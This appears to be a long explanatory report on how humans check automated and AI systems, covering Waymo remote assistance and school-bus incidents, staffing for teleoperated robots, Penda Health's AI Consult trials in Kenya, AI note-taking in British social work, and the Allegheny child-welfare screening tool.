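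In 2025 Waymo let the certification company TÜV SÜD spend several days at one of its remote assistance centres to examine Waymo's training and procedures. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that its agents give advice and don't drive, as the industry's best-practice guide requires. Such an audit can show that a company follows its procedures, but people outside the company still don't know how often agents make mistakes.

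Legislators have since focused on robotaxis that obstruct emergency crews. California's SB 1246 allows local penalties of up to $10,000 if a vehicle blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The car at the Austin shooting took under three minutes to move, so it would have been well within the 30-minute limit. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill to set national standards for how autonomous vehicles behave around emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

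### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus that had stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was on the opposite side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on such a road. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

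The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped and one just behind it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

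The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as a reason to doubt that. Waymo's safeguard protects better against a bad path than against a wrong "No". A car can reject a proposed path if its sensors show a cyclist in the way, but rejecting an answer to a factual question is much harder, since the car asked because it was unsure of the fact.

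Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed to the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so the use of staff abroad can't explain the mistake. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish why the agent answered "No". The remedy would depend on whether the agent misread the video or saw an outdated or unclear picture.

Waymo could make such a mistake less likely by requiring two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent wrongly answers "No" 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. They would probably both be wrong more often than that, because seeing the same video could lead them to make the same mistake. Still, when a car has already stopped safely, getting a second opinion does little harm compared with hitting a child.

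Earlier violations in Austin had a different cause. Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly identified themselves as blocking it, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

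The update did not end the violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents it was reviewing had happened after the company said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine what caused the later incidents. If other wrong answers from agents contributed, changes to the driving software alone won't prevent similar incidents. Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March.

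Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its safety chief, who said that human drivers in Austin had improperly passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year, while Waymo's cars had done so at least two dozen times by then. But human drivers encounter school buses far more often, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter. The NTSB investigation began in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, so the agency may not determine the probable cause until early 2027.

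### The operators' working day

The letters to Markey also describe remote staff's working hours, though only from the employers' side. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. Waymo's letter lists nine-hour shifts, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours at their screens, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, and work no more than five days in a row.

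May Mobility gives its remote agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and a lunch break. Managers assess them before each shift and remove anyone who is too tired. The company also records their screens and keeps phones out of reach. Aurora and May Mobility both say they do not punish staff for reporting fatigue, since operators who fear for their pay have a reason to hide that they are tired.

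Waymo's agents can log out whenever they need a rest, and the system passes their work to somebody else. The company measures their accuracy and how long they take to handle a request. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses the certificate for that task and must retrain. The demands for accuracy and speed conflict, because an agent who takes longer over a difficult picture may be more accurate but will have a worse handling time. A company can reduce that conflict by exempting high-stakes questions, such as those about school buses, from its speed targets.

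Operator training also varies by company. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. When a May Mobility agent could have handled a request better, the company turns it into a simulation that other agents can use in later training.

### Remote help for laundry and packing robots

A towel-folding robot can usually stop safely when something goes wrong, and the towel stays where it is while the operator looks. A delay that would make remote driving dangerous is therefore much less of a problem for Weave's staff.

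Weave and Ultra both report their results in a post by Physical Intelligence, whose models they use. Weave folds laundry for a laundromat in San Francisco. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's pre-training, the broad first stage of training, interventions per full load of laundry fell by 50%, and cases in which the robot missed its grasp at least twice in a row fell by 42%. Both versions were later trained for the task, so the comparison suggests that a company's own data can be especially useful if developers include it early.

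Ultra's robot packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. The company says better models have also made the work less tiring for its remote staff, but it gives no measurements of fatigue and doesn't say how many times people stepped in during the shift. If the shift lasted eight hours, the robot was not autonomous for about 17 minutes. That could mean about 100 interventions of ten seconds each, or 17 of a minute each. Short, frequent interruptions would be harder to combine with other work.

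Both companies have a commercial interest in these results and measured them without independent checks. The 96.4% figure comes from one shift that Ultra chose to show, so Ultra's average could be lower. The figure is still a useful starting point for estimating how many operators a fleet of such robots would need.

### How many operators does a robot fleet need?

Suppose a company has 100 robots, and each spends 3.6% of its working time in non-autonomous operation. If each robot occupies one operator for exactly that time, the fleet needs 100 × 0.036 = 3.6 full-time operators during each shift. That is enough only if the operators are busy every minute and the robots never need more operators at once than are on shift. If operators are busy only 60% of the time, the company needs 3.6 ÷ 0.6 = 6 operators.

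The spare time is useful because requests arrive unevenly. If the robots need help independently of one another, more than four will need it at once during about 29% of the shift, and more than six during about 7%. Robots would therefore often have to wait if the company had four operators, and much less often if it had six. The waits would be longer if many robots failed for the same reason, such as a delivery of unfamiliar packaging.

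A small fleet can't use its operators as efficiently as a large one. Ten robots take up only 36% of one operator's time on average, but the company must still have one person available, who has nothing to do for almost two-thirds of the shift. Companies can avoid this by supporting many customers' robots from one remote centre. Alternatively, someone at the customer's site could help the robots between other tasks, and would also know the site better.

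Robots that work around the clock need more staff. Keeping one operator seat filled all week takes 168 hours of work, or about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Six seats would need about 25 employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. By the same calculation, Waymo would need about 300 people to keep 70 agents on duty.

The estimate also depends on what the autonomy percentage includes. An operator needs time to connect, understand the scene and record what happened, and the robot may be autonomous again before the operator has finished. If these tasks double the operator's time per intervention, 100 robots need 12 operators instead of six. But if the 3.6% includes time robots spend waiting for someone to respond, the operators' workload is smaller. A buyer should ask the supplier for the operators' paid hours as well as the robots' autonomy percentage.

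Weave's intervention rate halved, but its need for operators would halve only if the remaining interventions took as long on average as before. Better models may first remove the easy cases, such as a corner that the robot almost grasped, and leave operators with harder ones, such as tangled garments. If the number of interventions halves but their average length rises by 50%, the operators' workload falls by only a quarter.

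### When the workplace is a home

Motional's remote agents can see outside the vehicle but have no access to cameras or microphones in the cabin. Household robots work in people's private space, so their operators can't be kept out of it in the same way.

The robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid household robot, NEO, in October 2025 and promised the first US deliveries in 2026. If NEO can't yet do a chore alone, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee sees through its cameras and guides it. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before its launch, a person controlled everything she saw it do.

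1X says that an operator can't take control without the owner's approval. Owners can also mark parts of the home as off limits, and the software can blur people in the video. But a robot that isn't allowed in the bedroom can't make the bed, and blurring people doesn't hide a bank letter or a box of medicine on the table.

An owner's approval also doesn't mean everyone in the home has consented. A visitor, a cleaner or a teenage child may not know that somebody is watching through the robot, and has no app to refuse with. A light or spoken announcement at the start of each session would at least let them leave the room or object. Owners who are ill or disabled may need the help so much that they can't easily refuse either.

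How long a company keeps the video matters as well. May Mobility says that after a session ends, it doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to its remote agents. But a company that wants its household robots to learn from corrections has a reason to store the video. It could let owners accept remote help without letting it train on their recordings, but the robots would then have fewer examples to learn from.

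## What happens when clinicians and AI check each other?

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes for mistakes, and the clinicians decide whether its warnings are right. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Njeri says she would have missed it on any other day. She also says only about half of the tool's recommendations help her, although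 the rest are seldom wrong.

### How AI Consult works during a visit

The officer types the patient's complaint, history, tests, diagnosis and medicines into an electronic record. Each time the officer finishes one of these fields, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda uses the general model without further training, but its staff wrote instructions for it that describe the clinics, summarise treatment guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems.

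The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan, which triggers another check, or leave it unchanged.

Penda first ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to decide what should trigger a red warning. It included missing vital signs but relaxed an early rule that required a fuller medical history than the clinics normally recorded.

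An older version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). Some said they saved it for complex or unclear cases. But a clinician who is wrongly confident sees no reason to press the button, and the boy with the apparent cold did not look like a complex case. Since January 2025 the check has run automatically.

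The model receives only what the clinician types. A recorded heart rate was enough to raise a suspicion about the boy, but someone had to listen to his chest. Clinicians also have to recognise when a warning doesn't fit local conditions. The older version mistook a Kenyan cough syrup for an antibiotic and recommended medicines that were unavailable in the country. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres, and read "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision".

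### Did clinicians make fewer mistakes?

Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting, and several of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Penda.

To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how many fewer errors the clinicians with AI Consult made, first in a settling-in month and then in the main study period, when Penda was pressing clinicians to use the tool.

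| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The February reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The later reductions were too large for that, with 95% confidence intervals of 6.9% to 24.2% for diagnosis and 6.8% to 18.3% for treatment.

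Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Given the 12.7% reduction, this implies that the reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that these unusually high error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported benefit.

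The reviewers often disagreed. When two of them scored the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This casts doubt on the exact number of errors, but it doesn't explain why clinicians with the tool did better, since random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

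A bigger difficulty is that the reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. By the end of the study, their notes ran to about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. A clinician who looked in a child's ears but didn't write it down could lose marks for not examining them. Some of the improvement, especially in history and examination, may therefore come from better record-keeping.

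### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved. It also ran the tool in the background for clinicians who couldn't see its warnings. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings was changing very little.

Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so warnings about the prescription came too late. Penda coached them to type during the visit. It also chose an experienced colleague at each clinic to help the others, and showed clinicians how their "left in red" rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda had also made the tool faster and rewritten some of its instructions during the first month, so the coaching may not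 fully explain the larger effect that followed.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also gives them a reason to follow wrong ones. One clinician complained of getting a red warning for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. That clinician could either accept a worse score or prescribe tablets that the patient couldn't keep down. Penda could reduce this pressure by reviewing a sample of unresolved warnings and leaving the mistaken ones out of the score.

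The colours were related to the quality of treatment. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% that ended in yellow and 34% that ended in green. A clinician should therefore take a red warning seriously but shouldn't treat a green tick as approval. For tests, the error rates were similar whatever the colour, at 29%, 33% and 31%.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with access and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians with access may have become better at medicine, or better at writing notes that pass the check. Their visits took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 in the other group, and the gap was widest when the tool ran many checks.

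### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a mostly different research team began a trial of the same tool at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers instead of patients because officers could apply what they learned from a warning to the next patient, even with the tool switched off. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

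The officers treated 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A case was a treatment failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm, including from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases met this definition, without knowing which group each patient was in.

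Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which can happen when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were sicker on average than Pipeline's, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" that Michigan Public reported is the adjusted figure, and the actual number of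 failures was slightly higher with the tool.

The family doctors also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes by officers with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions such as whether to give antibiotics for a fever, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

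### Why might better decisions not show up after 14 days?

Most of these patients would have recovered anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and 98% of patients whose officers had no AI help had no treatment failure in the two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

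The 2025 results give a rough idea of how small the change might be. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevents were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% reduction in treatment errors would cut the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The effect would be even smaller because some failures have nothing to do with the clinician's decision, for example when a patient stops taking the medicine. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a larger fall, to 1%.

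The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. This makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one could still matter for a network with 400,000 visits a year. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Good treatment can also leave a patient less satisfied. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. If a clinician rightly refuses antibiotics for a child's cold, the parent may come back a few days later because the child is still coughing. A clinic that counts that visit as a failure will have worse results on paper, even though the clinician made the correct decision.

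Some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, mainly prevents strokes and heart disease years later. But the trial gives no reason to expect a later benefit for this condition. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the relevant patients, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

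The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a reviewer might read a sensible plan that the model wrote and the officer only partly carried out. Researchers could check this by comparing the notes with what patients received at the pharmacy and what they remembered being told.

### Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

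In the safety study, Agweyu and colleagues looked at how clinicians used the older, push-button version between July and September 2024. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits, comparing the clinician's first notes, GPT-4o's advice and the final notes. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42, or 58% in total. They acted on only 22% of the helpful advice.

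Helpful advice still changed more visits because it was much more common. Clinicians used it to reduce a risk in their first notes in 118 visits (8.0%), while harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 visits. The detailed results show that the risk was fully removed in 67 of the 118 visits and partly removed in 51, although the study's abstract says it was fully removed in all 118. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

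The gap between 58% and 22% may exist because clinicians could often "follow" bad advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. It doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians prefer bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that in most of them the model had left a mistake uncorrected, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. The study therefore suggests that the AI is a poor safeguard when it makes the same mistake as the clinician, but it doesn't establish how often clinicians drop a sound plan for a bad one.

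Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the replies they rated in Obong’o and colleagues' study of the same version, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

The randomised trial provides similar evidence for the automatic version. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In most of these, the officer must have followed at least part of the advice, because officers rejected it outright in only 232 cases.

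Some of those officers may have had good reasons they didn't write down. Perhaps the patient could not afford the test, or looked much better in person than the notes suggested. A panel that reads only notes will miss this local knowledge, which is much of what the officer is there to add.

### Tests with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure how well doctors resist bad advice by planting errors in it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

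Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a similar test with ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose system. They gave error-free advice to one group of physicians and flawed advice to another. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the advice. Those who received the flawed advice still made less accurate diagnoses, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

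Doctors can also gain more from AI advice than they lose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

Physicians were more likely to accept the model's advice, whether right or wrong, when it came with a supporting citation. Those who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time with a citation, compared with 34% without one. Those who had been right resisted a wrong answer 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. If the citations caused these differences, they help overall only when the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where exactly one of the physician and the model is right.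 The questions that came with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole effect.

All the Penda studies used older OpenAI models, either GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The current version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study from April 2026 in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases, using GPT-5.4 for two of them. Newer models may give harmful advice less often, but reviewers would then have to read more records to find out whether clinicians catch it.

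## What do social workers and teachers correct in AI output?

When British social workers use AI transcription tools, the tool drafts the record of a visit and the social worker checks it, whereas at Penda's clinics the AI checks the clinician's notes.

### From a home visit to the official record

In the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan described how his staff in Dumfries and Galloway use Magic Notes, a transcription tool from the company Beam. At a home visit, the social worker asks the family's permission and puts a phone on the table to record the conversation. The tool transcribes the recording and drafts a note using a template the social worker has chosen. The social worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's case system. Beam deletes the recording within 90 days.

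Magic Notes cannot write to the case system, and Morgan says he would refuse to use it if it could, because a person has to take responsibility for the record. Some other local authorities are considering software that would transfer drafts automatically. That would save some copying but remove a step at which somebody has to handle the text.

People can prevent some errors before the visit by choosing a suitable template. Notes made with the general meeting template tend to include the weather and the football results, while the formal supervision template leaves them out. Morgan's council also gave Beam 10 to 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to base its template on. Morgan says a generic template is more likely to produce stigmatising language.

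Even a perfect transcript leaves out much of what happened in the room. If a mother says her son has been fine this week, the transcript records only her words. The social worker may know that she said the same just before the last crisis, and may have noticed that the boy, who usually talks a lot, was silent while his stepfather was there.

A tool that records only speech may miss that a client is visibly unwell and anxious, and such a client needs a different response from one who is well and alert. Katri Ylönen, who lectures in social work in Finland, makes this point in a newspaper piece that Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla* summarises. The worker could say such observations aloud during the visit, but Ylönen says this does not always work because many interpretations take shape only afterwards. It would also be awkward to say in front of a client that he looks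 neglected.

Some British social workers dictate their notes in the car instead of recording the conversation with the client. In Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, one describes talking to Magic Notes for 20 minutes about what the client said and what the social worker made of it. The draft needs changes, but the assessment still takes at most half as long as before. Dictation gets the social worker's judgement into the record, but the recording contains only their version, so nobody can use it to check what the client said.

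A recording can also make social workers trust their own observations less. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* describes a two-week trial in South Korea in which four social workers used an AI note-taking tool during home visits to older people. They found and corrected its errors while re-entering the notes into their usual systems. But they also began to compare their observations with the recording and the AI's citations, which they had come to treat as a kind of authority. Workers and clients spoke differently because they expected the tool to record them. Four workers are too few to show how common these effects are.

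### What the Ada Lovelace interviews found

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 for *Scribe and prejudice?* (February 2026), according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law. The invented mention of suicidal thoughts came from one of these interviews. The social worker could reject it because they had been part of the conversation, but a manager reading the same draft might have found it plausible.

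Social workers also rewrote language that was not factually wrong. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS audience that one social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Professional Social Work Magazine reports that others found the drafts "very academic and very formal". The wording matters because adults who grew up in care sometimes ask to read their files.

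Some interviewees halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. The saving depended partly on how they checked the draft. Some skimmed it for about two minutes, but others went through it line by line and saved no time.

Employers also decided how to use the time saved. At one local authority that adopted the tools to clear its backlog, social workers got through many more cases but still worked long hours. At another, which wanted to improve work-life balance, they could log off at five o'clock. One manager wanted to test whether staff could make two home visits a day instead of one. Each extra visit produces another draft to check, and a social worker who checks both drafts in the evening may confuse the two conversations.

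None of the interviewees said they had missed AI errors in their own notes, but some had seen such errors in colleagues' work. People can't report errors they failed to notice, so interviews can show that errors reach official files but not how often. The researchers also chose people who had used the tools, which leaves out colleagues who refused them. Most councils can't say how often errors reach files either, because they mainly measure time saved. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

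A council could estimate the number of errors in filed notes by asking two people to compare the same notes with the recordings. Suppose the first person finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second person found half of the errors the first person found, so if they worked independently, the second person's 15 errors are about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together they found 25, so they both missed about five. The true number would probably be higher, because errors that one person misses are often hard for the other to spot too. The council would have to do this before the supplier deletes the recordings.

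Researchers have also tested for gender bias that is hard to see in a single summary. In a study described by NIHR ASCRU, an English research unit for adult social care, two AI models summarised real anonymised notes about older people, once with the person's original gender and once with it swapped. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics, who published the results in 2025, found that Google's Gemma emphasised men's health needs more than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference.

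The British Association of Social Workers warns in its guidance that accountability ultimately rests with the social worker who uses an AI tool, and that liability increases if they use it on a personal device without their employer's permission, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. Participants in a discussion reported in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* debated whether detailed rules from the regulator would conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own practice. Without such rules, a social worker who skims a draft for two minutes can't know whether a tribunal would consider that enough.

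### What carers think of human review

The people described in these records also have views on who should check them. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,127 carers in England for an experiment and analysed answers from 1,102. About half cared for someone who had been through a social care needs assessment, and 10% had been through one themselves.

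Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. The researchers randomly varied how the social worker took notes. In one version, the social worker typed notes and reviewed them afterwards. In another, an AI tool summarised a recording and the social worker checked and corrected the summary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it. The carers then said whether they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. The table shows the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed for five of the statements.

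| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Dealt with Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

The unchecked summary did worse than both the checked summary and typed notes on eight of the nine statements, all except whether the process collected only the minimum necessary information. The checked summary did about as well as typed notes on six statements, although the paper's text gives the number as five. Typed notes did better on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only what was necessary. Jed Meers said in the webinar that the checked summary scored significantly higher than typed notes on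 information and transparency, but the published analysis found no significant difference on either.

Nobody read about typed notes that the social worker had failed to review, so the experiment can't separate dislike of unchecked AI from dislike of careless record-keeping. It also measured how fair the process seemed, not whether the notes were accurate. The carers read that the social worker had made sure the summary was accurate, but a two-minute skim would not guarantee that. A council could therefore gain the public's trust by promising human review, even if the reviewers caught few errors.

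Several carers suggested in their comments that the person assessed should also get a copy of the note and be able to correct it. This would add a check, because a client can tell when the medicine is wrong or a joke has been recorded as a complaint, even if the social worker misheard it too. Others doubted that a tool could capture tone or distress. In Alex's case, a summary could report the words accurately but leave out the tears.

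### Hotline workers and wrong risk scores

Social workers can sometimes catch an error even when they were not part of the original conversation, if they have another source of information. The best-known evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began showing its call screeners a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of later being removed from home. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model built for this one job and not a general-purpose system. The screener takes the call, looks at the family's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. At the highest scores, an investigation was the default, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

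For a time, the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

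The screeners could do this because they had access to the correct information. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that some of the miscalculated inputs concerned the family's earlier contact with child welfare, which the screeners could look up in the county's data systems. If the model had missed two earlier investigations, for example, a screener who opened the file could have seen that a low score didn't fit the family's history, even without understanding the software fault.

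The same summary distinguishes two ways people fail to correct a machine. In an error of omission, they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong recommendation despite information that contradicts it. Access to records helps with both, but only if the records are accurate. An invented sentence in an AI-drafted case note could defeat this check, because a later screener would be relying on a file that contains the error.

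The study examined real past decisions and didn't assign wrong scores at random, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. The screeners also missed some errors. The result shows that people with independent information can resist a faulty score, but it doesn't show that they do so reliably.

Researchers disagree about whether the tool made decisions fairer. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of screeners' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have decided. The algorithm would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, compared with 9 points under the screeners. Screeners told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limits. County officials objected that the algorithm never decides alone. Katherine Rittenhouse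 and two of the tool's developers compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, and found that some racial gaps had narrowed.

Both findings can be true, because screeners with the tool may be fairer than screeners were without it and also fairer than the tool would be by itself. Neither finding shows whether the score measures the right thing. The score predicts removal from home, which depends partly on how the authorities treat a family, and it draws on public records, which contain more about families who rely on public services.

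Oregon announced in 2022 that it would stop using a screening algorithm inspired by Allegheny County's. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining complaints that Allegheny's tool could discriminate against parents with disabilities. The county was still using the tool at the time and defended it as an aid to its staff.

### Tutors who checked every message

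A tutor who supervises an AI in a live chat has to check every message, rather than one score per referral as a hotline screener does. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (November 2025) reports a trial of this kind of supervision by Google and the British maths platform Eedi, with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which the messages were drafted by Google's LearnLM, a general-purpose language model with further training for teaching. A tutor read each LearnLM draft and revised it until they would have been happy to send it themselves.

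The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. About one draft in a thousand contained a factual error, so nearly all the larger edits must have concerned the teaching approach rather than the accuracy of the maths. For example, tutors described stepping in when LearnLM kept asking questions of a pupil who was becoming frustrated. They also praised its questions, and several said they had learned new teaching techniques from it.

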